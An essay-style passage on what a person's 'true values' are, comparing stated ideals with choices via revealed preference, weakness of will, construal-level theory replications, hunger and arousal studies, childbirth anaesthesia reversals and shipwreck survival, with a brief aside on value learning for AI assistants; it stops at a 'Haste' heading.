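# True values: stated ideals, choices under pressure, and learning from inconsistent preferences

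## What could a person's true values be?

People often fail to act on the ideals they profess. They mean to save more or keep their temper, but do something else when the moment comes. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about whether ideals or conduct show what a person values, and some doubt that either does. The disagreement matters in practice when someone acts on another person's behalf. That may be a trustee, a government or, now, an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose designers want it to serve its users' values.

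Suppose Ana says every January that she wants to give a tenth of her income to charity, but in nine months out of ten she spends the money on herself. She could sign a binding standing order that would send the tenth to charity on payday, before she could spend it, but she hasn't. She is sincere in January, and nobody forces her to spend the money on herself in the other months.

Ana's choices suggest that she cares more about her own spending than about giving. Her stated ideal (a goal or principle that a person sincerely professes, whether or not she acts on it) suggests that she cares about giving but is bad at it. Her true values might instead be what she would want if she thought the matter through, or what she would bind herself to if doing so were easy. Or there may be no fact of the matter, and she simply leans one way in January and another way in a shop. People who defend these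 answers often mean different things by "preference", so the definitions need some care.

### Preference as a ranking and preference as a choice

Philosophers mostly use the word "preference" to mean a comparison that somebody makes from her own point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. Theorists usually add two requirements. Completeness means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. When both hold, she can rank a finite set of options in a single order from best to worst, perhaps with ties.

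This does not explain how anyone could discover the ranking. Early economists explained choices by the pursuit of pleasure, so they took a person to prefer whatever gave her more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that economists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. A person's revealed preference is the ranking of options that her actual choices imply. In the simplest construction, X counts as at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y.

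Applied literally, this makes Ana indifferent between spending and giving. In nine months she spends when she could have given, so spending is at least as good as giving. In the tenth she gives when she could have spent, so giving is at least as good as spending. But indifference fits neither what she says in January nor her bank statements. An economist could treat the tenth month as noise, or argue that it differed in some way (perhaps she had just received a bonus). Either is probably sensible, but both add an assumption that isn't in the record of her choices.

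Most economists have not fully followed Samuelson. Many philosophers hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so choices are at best evidence of preferences. On this view, which Strohmaier and Messerli take in *Preference Change* (2023), a preference for one singer over another is a state of the listener's brain that helps cause her choice of music. One argument for the view is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Ana thought that charities waste most of what they receive, she might keep her money even though she cared deeply about the people it was meant for, and we could not learn this from her choices alone. Another argument is that people have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery.

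The same dispute affects how to interpret Ana's January statement. It can be read as an introspective report from someone with better access to her own mind than anyone else has, or as verbal behaviour, with no more authority than any other action, such as buying a coat.

### Reflection, resolve and distance

An idealised preference is what a person would want under specified better conditions. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, it is what she would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work this out from her actual preferences and circumstances.

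A person may also have no true preference to discover. Suppose Ana has never settled how giving compares with her own comforts, so her ranking has a gap. If reflection could fill the gap in only one way, her idealised preference already exists and she has yet to discover it. If reflection could fill it in several ways, thinking it over would create a preference, and she might have formed a different one in another week or with another adviser. If she cannot compare the two goods at all, reflection may never fill the gap. Some psychologists suspect that such indeterminacy is common. Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in 1993 that people construct their overall preferences when someone asks for them, and that how the question is asked influences the result.

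A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. The usual example is an addicted smoker who would prefer not to want to smoke. Ana may also wish that shops tempted her less. Second-order preferences can also go against a person's ideals. A daydreamer may prefer not to long for what she can never have, and Ana might wish to be rid of an ambition that makes her feel guilty every winter.

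Weakness of will, in its traditional sense, is free and intentional action against one's own better judgement, where "better judgement" means only a judgement about which option is better overall. Donald Davidson's 1970 definition has three conditions: the agent does b intentionally, she believes she could do a instead, and she judges that, all things considered, a would be better. She must hold that judgement when she acts. Ana meets the definition if she stands in a shop in March, thinks she really ought to give the money away, and buys the coat. If by March she thinks the coat is the better use of the money, she has changed her mind and does not meet it.

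Philosophers disagree about what weakness of will is and whether it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out R. M. Hare's argument that the traditional kind is impossible, because sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves doing it when one can. On Hare's view, if Ana was able to give and did not, she never fully judged that she ought to. Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as unreasonably abandoning a resolution, which is an intention a person forms to withstand the inclinations she expects to feel later. Holton could call Ana weak-willed even if she had persuaded herself by March that she need not give, but only if in January she resolved to give rather than just saying she wanted to. Her bank statements are therefore consistent with her having betrayed her values, revised them or never quite had them.

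Timing may matter for another reason. In *Temporal Construal*, the psychologists Trope and Liberman propose that people represent distant events by a few abstract features that seem to capture their essence, and near events by concrete and incidental details. The economist Robin Hanson used this theory to distinguish near mode, concrete thinking about close things, from far mode, abstract thinking about distant ones. LessWrong's wiki page *near far thinking* associates "here", "now" and "me" with detail and feasible, safe acts, and "there", "then" and "them" with abstraction, symbolic concerns and confident predictions. In January Ana is thinking about a year of giving and the kind of person who gives, while on payday she is thinking about a coat. In Overcoming Bias' *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson claims that people are more idealistic in far mode. He also thinks they are more deluded and hypocritical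 in that mode, so anyone who accepts his account still needs an argument for trusting Ana's January ideals over her payday choices.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking fits them all. They can change over time, vary with the framing or setting, or form a cycle, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In the standard example of inconsistency between times, someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefers, today, two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Economists' usual model of delay, which Samuelson proposed in 1937, divides the value of a good by (1 + r) for every day of waiting, where r is a fixed discount rate. An extra day then reduces the value by the same proportion whenever it falls, so a person who will not wait a day for the second apple now should not be willing to wait a day for it in 50 days either. Hyperbolic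 discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then flattens out, allows the pattern. Suppose two apples are worth twice as much as one, and divide the value by 1 plus twice the number of days. One apple today is then worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth about 0.67, while one apple in 50 days is worth about 0.010 and two in 51 days are worth about 0.019. If the person keeps discounting this way, she will change her mind when day 50 arrives. Ana may be like this about money. In January, giving in June looks better to her than spending in June, but when June comes it no longer does.

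How options are framed can change a person's preference, even when the date and the options stay the same. The philosopher Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?*, draws on work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to point out that people's preferences often depend on apparently irrelevant features of the situation, such as the order in which they see the options. For example, Ana might tick the charity box on a payroll form when it is at the top but not when it is at the bottom.

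Not every such shift is a fault. A visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home may leave when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor's ranking of tea and home appears to reverse because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer. Before calling a choice inconsistent, an observer has to decide which differences between two situations a sensible person may care about, and that decision is partly a judgement about values.

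Circular preferences are stranger. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she considers an improvement. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She now has the stamp she brought and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. This argument against circular preferences is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes she will keep paying no matter how much she has already lost. But people do sometimes have such preferences, as in the experimental results from Tversky (1969) that Strohmaier and Messerli cite. They can arise when someone compares each pair of options on whichever feature differs most between them.

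These cases differ in whether the person has a consistent ranking at all. If Ana's preferences only reverse over time, she has a consistent ranking on any given date, and the problem is which date should count. Similarly, if preferences change only with framing, the problem is which setting should count. The stamp collector has no consistent ranking even at one moment in one shop. Asking her to choose at her best moment would not help, because none of the three stamps is best by her own preferences.

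### Prediction, welfare and authority

Arguments about true values often fail to distinguish what predicts a person's behaviour, what is good for her, and whose instruction someone acting for her should follow. Ana's case shows that these are separate questions.

Few things predict her behavior better than her record. The best guess is that she will spend the money next month, and her January statement should change that guess little, because the months in the record also followed statements like it. A forecaster could predict her behavior well without having an opinion about what she values.

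Whether spending is good for her depends on what welfare is. It might be her material conditions, the satisfaction of her wishes, or a state of mind such as happiness. Samuelson seems to have been inconsistent about whether choice is linked to welfare. He disclaimed any connection between welfare and the utility in his 1937 model, but according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he introduced revealed preference a year later to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off.

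Ana's ideal makes the link between preference and welfare even harder to draw, because it is mostly about other people. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977 that people's preferences reflect commitments to others, to justice and to tradition as well as their own interests. Giving away a tenth of her income might be what Ana most wants and still leave her somewhat worse off. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences casts doubt on the idea that one concept of preference can be strongly tied to both choice and welfare.

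A person's considered judgement can also be wrong. Nomy Arpaly describes a student, Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing unhappiness each time she reconsiders. Emily's talents are in other fields. She has good reason to quit, even if she does so on impulse and against her better judgement.

Suppose Ana has an assistant who manages her account. In March she tells him to pay for the coat, but he remembers January. Even if he were sure that giving the money to charity would make her happier, that alone would not permit him to send it. Grill separates care, which concerns a person's wellbeing, from respect, which concerns her will, and asks which part of her will deserves respect. John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows why this question is needed. A man steps onto a bridge that is about to give way, and there is no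 time to warn him. He chooses to cross, but he does not want to fall into the river, and Mill thought a bystander could pull him back without any real infringement of his liberty.

Unlike the man on the bridge, Ana knows what the coat costs and what the money could do elsewhere. Grill argues that choices and preferences both deserve respect, and that what he calls true preferences deserve more of it. By these he means the informed and coherent part of the preferences a person actually has, which is a more modest standard than what she would want under ideal conditions. Robert Sugden, whom Grill criticises, thinks public policy should respect people's choices whether or not they reflect coherent preferences. If his view carries over from policy to private assistants, the assistant should buy the coat. On Grill's view, the assistant has some reason to buy it and some reason to object, and which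 is stronger depends on whether Ana's wish to give fits with the rest of what she wants. Her silence about the standing order, a simple commitment device (an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices), might suggest that it doesn't fit, though she might just dislike paperwork.

If the assistant is a machine, its designers have to settle this in advance. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their behaviour, statements or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. A system that learned only to imitate Ana's record would spend her money nine months out of ten, and its accuracy would be no evidence that she had authorised the spending. At the other end of the range, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on wishes that nobody yet has. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the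 AI would do what humanity's extrapolated wishes would agree on. Extrapolation means working out what people would want after specified changes in their knowledge, reasoning or character.

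## Do people follow their ideals mainly when a choice is distant?

Construal-level theory offers an explanation for why Ana chooses differently in January and on payday. Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. The theory first dealt with distance in time, and psychologists later extended it to distance in space, social distance (how unlike oneself another person is) and likelihood.

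The explanation holds only if distance makes people think more abstractly and abstract thinking gives general values more weight. Some experiments test one of these links, while others test whether distance makes people more principled overall. The results have differed, so it matters which claim an experiment tests.

Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* why psychologists expected the first link. Abstract ideas are more likely to still apply when the context changes. For example, a request to "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere, while "play a CD" only makes sense where people have CDs. Someone planning for next year therefore does well to think about features that will probably still hold, such as what makes an option desirable, rather than details such as its practical difficulties. In an experiment by Todorov,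 Goren and Trope (2007), people were more willing to sign up for appealing promotional campaigns, and less willing to sign up for convenient ones, when the campaigns were less likely to happen.

### Experiments on ideals

Eyal and colleagues (2009) asked people how many hours they would volunteer in the near or distant future, and reported that the timing affected their answers. This is close to Ana's case, but people only stated what they intended to do. They can offer hours for next year without giving up anything today, and they may also expect to be less busy by then.

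Other experimenters varied how abstractly people thought instead of how distant the choice was. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* discusses a study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* that prompted some participants to think abstractly and others to think concretely, and gave a third group no prompt. One question was whether participants would go out of their way to recycle a phone battery. People's answers fitted their values better after abstract thinking. The group without a prompt answered like the concrete group, and Hanson concludes that people usually think in near, or concrete, mode.

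Verplanken and Holland (2002) found something similar with shopping. Participants they had not primed with environmental values did not choose products that fitted those values or look for the relevant information. This suggests that a value has to come to mind before it can affect a choice. But a reminder on payday might bring a value to mind just as well as a distant date.

Frimer and colleagues (2014), quoted on Overcoming Bias, compared two ways of asking people about their goals. When people rated goals on an inventory, they presented themselves as caring equally about helping themselves and others. When they described their lives and goals in their own words, their goals were mainly about helping themselves. The difference appeared in both individualist and collectivist cultures but was larger in individualist ones. In a second study, the ratings resembled those of people playing a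 highly prosocial character, while the descriptions resembled those of people playing a selfish one. Participants in a third study called the motives in their descriptions more realistic and those in their ratings more idealistic. Asking them to be idealistic made the descriptions more moral, and asking them to be realistic made the ratings more selfish.

The Frimer studies are good evidence that the form of a question affects how idealistic people sound. They are weaker evidence about abstraction, because an inventory also lists goals that people might never have mentioned. Ana would probably tick "helping the poor" on a list but leave it out of an account of her week. Both methods rely on self-report, so neither shows what people do.

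### Does distance make thinking more abstract?

In a classic 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope gave 32 participants a list of 19 activities and asked them to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Some participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. On average, the next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92). With so few participants, this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.66.

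Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers. They found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, and another on the judgements and behaviour that the theory predicts from abstraction. Independent laboratories found effects about as large as those from Trope and Liberman's laboratories. But the pattern of results suggested that some studies with small effects had not been published. Adding 39 hypothetical missing studies lowered the estimated effect on abstraction to 0.30. Soderberg and colleagues noted that this correction can overshoot when the true effect varies between studies, and that unreliable measures push estimates the other way. They hoped that the errors would partly cancel.

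Later work makes that look optimistic. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several rival corrections for publication bias, and estimated that the effect on abstraction was close to zero. They also found many more positive results than studies of that size should have produced. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from its own statistical analysis, and offered it as a prediction for a large replication project then in preparation.

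Corrections like these depend on guesses about unpublished studies, so a large new experiment with a plan fixed in advance is better evidence. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, report the results of that project, the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR). It involved 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The team repeated Liberman and Trope's experiment and a 2006 experiment on distance in space by Fujita and colleagues, and built two new ones on the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues published the final version in 2026, with these results:

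| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect (participants) | CLIMR effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 (32) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Moving to a nearby or a faraway city | 0.55 (68) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | A friend's move with a 95% or 5% chance of happening | New experiment | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
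| Social | A similar or dissimilar person acting | New experiment | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that the team could distinguish from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. A study would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the median earlier study had 70.

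The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions also tend to be more flattering ("securing the house" sounds better than using a key), and participants chose the flattering ones for people like themselves. After the team adjusted for this, the effect of social distance disappeared and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

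Defenders of the theory blame the way the project was carried out. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, lists inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both found an effect of time.

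The complaint about attention has some basis, since 17% of participants failed a question about what they had just imagined. Excluding them hardly changed the estimates, although the interval for time then included zero. Bad translations should have made results differ between languages, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign of that. The questionnaire was also sensitive to changes in abstraction, since telling people directly to think more abstractly shifted their answers by 1.42 standard deviations in earlier tests. But it measures only one aspect of abstraction, whether people describe an action by its purpose or by its steps, and a better instrument might find more. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions of design and measurement, and argues that psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates rather than declare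 them successes or failures.

Other replications besides CLIMR have failed. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already tried twice to reproduce the effect of likelihood and had not found it, using 115 and 120 participants where the original experiments had 20 and 34. A conference abstract, SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly selected studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate. Selecting them at random guards against sceptics picking the weakest experiments to repeat.

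Imagining a later date probably does little to make people think abstractly, at least as these studies measure it. CLIMR did not test whether distance affects moral judgements or intentions, and distance could affect them without making people think more abstractly.

### Moral judgement

The theory seems likely to hold for moral judgement, since moral rules are general while excuses depend on the details of a case. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) used stories in which someone breaks a moral rule but the circumstances prevent any harm. They predicted that people would judge the acts more harshly from a distance, because they would give the rule more weight than the circumstances, and the judgements were indeed harsher.

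Other laboratories could not reproduce the result for distance in time. Gong and Medin report in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)* that their 2012 study found the opposite, and Žeželj and Jokić found no reliable difference. However, Žeželj and Jokić did find that people judged more harshly when social distance was greater, and Agerström and Björklund (2009) found that people were harder on those who failed to help when the situation was further in the future.

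Experimenters often induce abstract thinking by asking people "why" questions, and concrete thinking by asking "how" questions. Three research groups found that "why" questions made people more lenient about moral rules, although the theory implied that they should make people stricter. In one of the three, the difference was only marginally significant.

Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggested that asking why someone broke a rule brings excuses to mind. In their test of 83 students, those who considered why the person had acted reported thinking more about the circumstances and less about the rule. Žeželj and Jokić then asked 107 students to judge good deeds. Those who considered why someone had done the deed rated its virtue 4.47 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.87 for those who considered how, a difference that was again marginal.

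The explanation is plausible, but accepting it makes the theory much less predictive. If an abstract question can lead people either to the principle or to the excuses, depending on its subject, nobody can predict whether thinking abstractly will bring Ana closer to her ideals. She might think of people in need when asked why she wants to give, but of the heating bill when asked why she didn't give last March.

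### Is far mode for talking?

In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, Hanson goes beyond what the psychologists tested and describes far mode as having evolved more for talking, and near mode more for doing. He thinks people use near mode when a decision's personal consequences matter more, and far mode when the image it projects matters more. On this view, people profess ideals because doing so made their ancestors look good. Hanson then asks whether people who profess ideals but ignore them are mistaken about what they want.

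Frimer and colleagues give a similar explanation. They distinguish the self as "actor", which is how a person appears to others, from the self as "agent", which carries out her plans. On their account, the actor's moral goals help her stay in the group, and the agent's selfish goals help her survive. Their results fit this explanation, but they assume that filling in an inventory makes people see themselves through others' eyes, and the difference between ratings and descriptions could have other causes. In Lammers's 2012 experiments, distance in time made people judge others' morality more harshly and their own more leniently, which fits Hanson's cynicism rather better.

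Even a strong effect of distance on ideals would not show that far mode evolved to make a good impression. The psychologists' own explanation, that general ideas carry over better from one context to another, predicts the same effect without an audience. Readers of Hanson proposed another explanation. People know their basic values fairly well in either mode, but the practical obstacles to a distant choice are hard to foresee, so values play a larger part in the decision. Hanson's account would gain support over these two if people professed fewer ideals when nobody could hear them, with the date of the choice held fixed, and if professing ideals won them allies. Neither finding would prove that far mode evolved to make a good impression, but both would be more relevant than another experiment comparing choices about tomorrow with choices about next year.

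Hanson has also collected cases that fit badly with the idea that far mode makes people idealistic. In Overcoming Bias' *Far Idealism Puzzles*, he notes that people help more when they picture one particular person in need than when they picture a large group. Ana, for example, might give more after seeing a photograph of one hungry child than after a January evening spent thinking about global poverty. People also care less about those who are socially distant and about outcomes further in the future. In one experiment, people with three weeks to return a questionnaire were less likely to put it off when it led them to think concretely. Hanson suggests that near and far are not the only influences on idealism. That is reasonable, but it means the theory predicts little about charity in particular.

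### If the effects are small

Ana's bank statements show a gap between what she says and what she does, whether or not construal-level theory explains it. Hyperbolic discounting could also explain why she changes her mind when the date arrives, without any change in how abstractly she thinks.

The two explanations make different predictions. If discounting is responsible, Ana's resolve should weaken mainly when the alternative to giving is an immediate pleasure, and less when the benefits of both options come later, as when she chooses between the charity and her pension. If distance works through abstraction, her ideals should influence her less as the date approaches in both cases. Eyal and colleagues' result about volunteering does not show which explanation is right, because an hour of volunteering is also an hour of leisure lost.

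In the replications, moving a date by a year barely changed how abstractly people thought. Someone who trusts ideals therefore can't assume that asking Ana about next year will bring hers out, and someone who trusts choices can't dismiss her January statement as the product of a special way of thinking about distant things.

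## What do choices made under pressure show?

People think in much the same way whether they imagine tomorrow or next year, but being in severe pain or having ten seconds to decide changes their thinking much more. One common view is that people show what they are really like in such moments. Another is that someone in severe pain is not herself, so others should be slow to take her requests as her considered wishes.

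A choice under pressure is one a person makes in pain, fear, craving or haste, under threat, or when she stands to lose a lot. These pressures could affect choices in different ways. Hunger and pain change how much she wants something, while haste limits how much she can consider. Someone who threatens her changes her options by attaching a penalty to one of them. A real loss may not affect her state of mind, and may only mean that she must now give up something she had previously just imagined giving up. Ana mainly faces a real loss, perhaps with some craving for the coat, so results about pain may not apply to her.

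### Hunger and arousal

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each employee chose either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, for delivery a week later, and knew what time of day it would arrive. Some chose right after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again.

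| When choosing ahead | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Of those who first chose fruit, switched to unhealthy | Of those who first chose unhealthy, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% | 8% |

People considered how hungry they would be later, but their present hunger also influenced their choices. When people expected to be hungry at delivery, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry at the time of choosing, and 56% did if they were full. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap. A person in a calm, or "cold", state finds it hard to imagine what she will want in a "hot" state such as hunger, and vice versa. The gap appears to be about the same size in both directions. In a later experiment, hungry people bid 20 cents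 too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

The empathy gap does not explain why people changed their minds on the day. About 70 of the 99 who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Employees who were hungry both times knew what hunger felt like when they first chose, yet most of the few who had picked fruit still switched. So did most of the fruit-choosers who were full both times. Read and van Leeuwen compare these employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Those smokers know how strong the craving is but demand self-control only of their future selves.

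An extra weight on the present is enough to produce this pattern, even if her hunger and knowledge stay the same. Suppose fruit gives 25 units of benefit in the period when she eats it and 200 in the next, chocolate gives 100 in each, and she counts any benefit later than the present at half its value. If she chooses for now, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. If both snacks are a period away, she halves all the benefits. Fruit is then worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, so she plans to eat fruit.

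Sexual arousal seems to have a similar effect on what people say they would do. In *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006), 35 male students at Berkeley answered questions privately on a laptop, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), and 24 of them answered both in a neutral state and while aroused. Arousal lowered their average answer from 88 to 69 on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know. It raised their average from 20 to 45 on whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no. But their average answer on whether withdrawal carries a risk of pregnancy was 92 in both states. Twelve of the men answered again in a neutral state at least a day later, and their answers had returned to where they started.

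The men were answering questions about imagined situations. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers given while aroused better predict what the men would really do in that state, but they couldn't check this. Even if those answers are better predictions, they don't show that a man values what he does when aroused, just as Ana's bank statements don't show that she values coats above charity.

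Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raised the simpler worry that the aroused men might have answered carelessly because they had to manage pictures and an arousal meter as well as the questions. Careless answers would average about 50. On the items expected to rise with arousal, the average was 36 in the neutral condition and 53 in the aroused one, so carelessness could have produced a similar rise. To test this, they played erotic or neutral stories to 84 students and then to another 86, with women in both samples, and asked about breaking sexual and non-sexual norms. The erotic stories raised only the answers about sex, which counts against carelessness. The effect appeared in women as well as men.

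However, they left out 16 students from the first experiment and 19 from the second because the stories had not affected their arousal as intended. With those students included, the effect in the second experiment was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The exclusions could also have biased the comparison, because the students who remained in the erotic group may have been easier to arouse, and such people might give more permissive answers in any state. The thesis *Love on the Brain* also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the Berkeley experiment. Arousal probably makes people more willing to take sexual risks, but 24 men are too few to show by how much.

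### A wish that reverses in labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women at several points about their preferences for anaesthesia during childbirth. About a month before the birth, and again in early labour, they generally preferred to avoid it. In active labour, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they again leaned towards avoiding anaesthesia.

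A woman who calmly judges that she would rather do without anaesthesia, then asks for it, could be having a lapse in which pain makes her act against her judgement. If she says "I know I'll be sorry, but give it to me", she is weak-willed in Davidson's sense, but if she says "I had no idea it would be like this", she has changed her mind.

Her words would also fit the view that labour gives her better information. A woman who has never given birth has to guess how bad the pain will be. If she guesses too low, her earlier wish was about a milder experience than the one she is having. *Women's experiences of pharmacological and non-pharmacological pain relief methods for labour*, a review of interview studies, describes women who decided during pregnancy to have an epidural (an anaesthetic injection in the lower back) because an earlier labour without drugs had gone badly. They had learned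 from that labour and still held to what they had learned when they were calm.

Most of the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study did not keep the preference they had in labour, which seems to count against this reading. So does the fact, noted by George Loewenstein in *Out of Control* (1996), that women who had given birth before also reversed their preferences. But people may remember that a pain was terrible without being able to recall what it felt like, so a month later a woman may know no more about the pain than she did in pregnancy. Her old wish could then have returned because she forgot, which would not make it better informed than her wish in labour.

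The shift could also be a real change of preference, with no mistake at any point. People want a heavy coat in January and not in July, and neither preference is truer than the other. Similarly, a woman might care more about an unmedicated birth when she is not in pain and more about relief when she is, and know this about herself.

Some women who ask for an epidural after saying they wanted to avoid one may not have changed their minds. *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor* records the wishes of first-time mothers before labour, two of whom wanted to avoid an epidural but said they would use one if necessary. If either asked for one at the height of labour, she would be following her plan, but a questionnaire that asked only whether she wanted an epidural would record a change of mind.

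Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversals to hyperbolic discounting, which could explain why relief becomes so attractive once it is minutes away. Loewenstein objected that such discounting should make women change their minds as labour approaches, before the pain starts. He thought the pain itself was the more likely cause.

It would take more evidence to separate these readings:

- Researchers could ask women before labour to predict how bad the pain will be and what they will ask for. If labour mainly supplies information, women who predict the pain accurately should rarely reverse. If preferences really depend on pain, those women should reverse as often as others but see it coming.
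- Women could record a message during labour about how the pain feels and what they want, then hear it a month later before stating a preference for the next birth. If the old wish had returned because they had forgotten the pain, the recording should weaken it.
- Midwives could ask a woman again an hour after an epidural, when the pain has gone but labour continues. If she now wishes she had refused, that would suggest a lapse, although it is easy to be brave about a pain that has stopped.
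- Researchers could ask in pregnancy how staff should treat a later request. A woman who expects to ask and wants staff to talk her out of it sees her future request as a lapse. One who wants them to grant it does not. (Whether an advance directive should bind her later self is a further question.)

There is some evidence about how women feel afterwards. In a hospital study, *The facilitating factors and barriers encountered*, 95 of 157 women had an epidural, most after trying other methods such as walking, breathing exercises or a shower. Women said they were not disappointed with it, despite some mild side effects. However, Kuipers and van Beeck (2022) note in *Predictors associated with low-risk women's pre-labour intention for intrapartum pain relief* that a birth that departs from a woman's intentions about pain relief can leave her with negative feelings.

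These findings are compatible. A woman can be glad she had the epidural and still be sorry she needed it, or hope to manage without one next time. A month after the birth, Christensen-Szalanski asked the women about their next birth, so his results do not show that they regretted their choice.

### Danger at sea

In a shipwreck, one person's place in a lifeboat may mean another person's death. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared the Titanic, which sank in about two hours and forty minutes in 1912, with the Lusitania, which sank in 18 minutes after a torpedo hit it in 1915. The ships and their passengers were quite similar. On the Titanic, women, children and passengers in the higher classes were more likely to survive. On the Lusitania, the fittest people were more likely to survive. Torgler told Science News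 that people on the Lusitania only had time to act on instinct, and that social norms need time to appear.

Hanson's *Far Idealism Puzzles*, on Overcoming Bias, lists this contrast among the patterns that fit his account of far mode. But two ships are a very small sample, and these two differed in more than how fast they sank. The Lusitania tilted so steeply that its crew could hardly launch the boats on one side, and many passengers never got near a lifeboat, so they had no place to give up.

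*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) examined 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, involving more than 15,000 people. Women were much less likely to survive than men. According to figures Elinder and Erixson gave at the time, 17.8% of the women survived, compared with 34.5% of the men. When the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, 5.4% of the women and 22% of the men survived. Captains and crew also survived more often than passengers.

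The working paper *Every Man for Himself!* (2012) found no sign that slow sinkings favoured women, but it did find that captains could enforce the norm of saving women first. The Titanic's passengers may therefore have followed the norm as much because officers enforced it as because of their own ideals. If so, the evacuation is partly evidence of how people act when someone in authority tells them what to do.

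Elinder and Erixson's data do not quite support their conclusion that "every man for himself" best describes human behaviour in such situations. Survival depends on strength, clothing, swimming ability and where someone is when the ship begins to tilt, as well as on who pushes past whom. Crew members know the ship and are often awake and on deck. If every man on board had tried to help, more men than women might still have survived. The data do show that any norm of saving women first was usually too weak, or took effect too late, to make up for women's disadvantages.

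Researchers who study emergencies on land often find people helping each other. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reviews evidence that survivors still follow ordinary norms. In a crowd crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more than women tried to help men. In the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire, people gave more help to the old and infirm than to the able-bodied. People also stay with family and friends when leaving would be safer.

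Danger can have lasting effects too. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* cites a meta-analysis of 16 papers in which people affected by war consistently cooperated more in experimental games than people less affected by it. Those games took place after the danger had passed, so they provide little evidence of how people act while they are in danger.

### Haste

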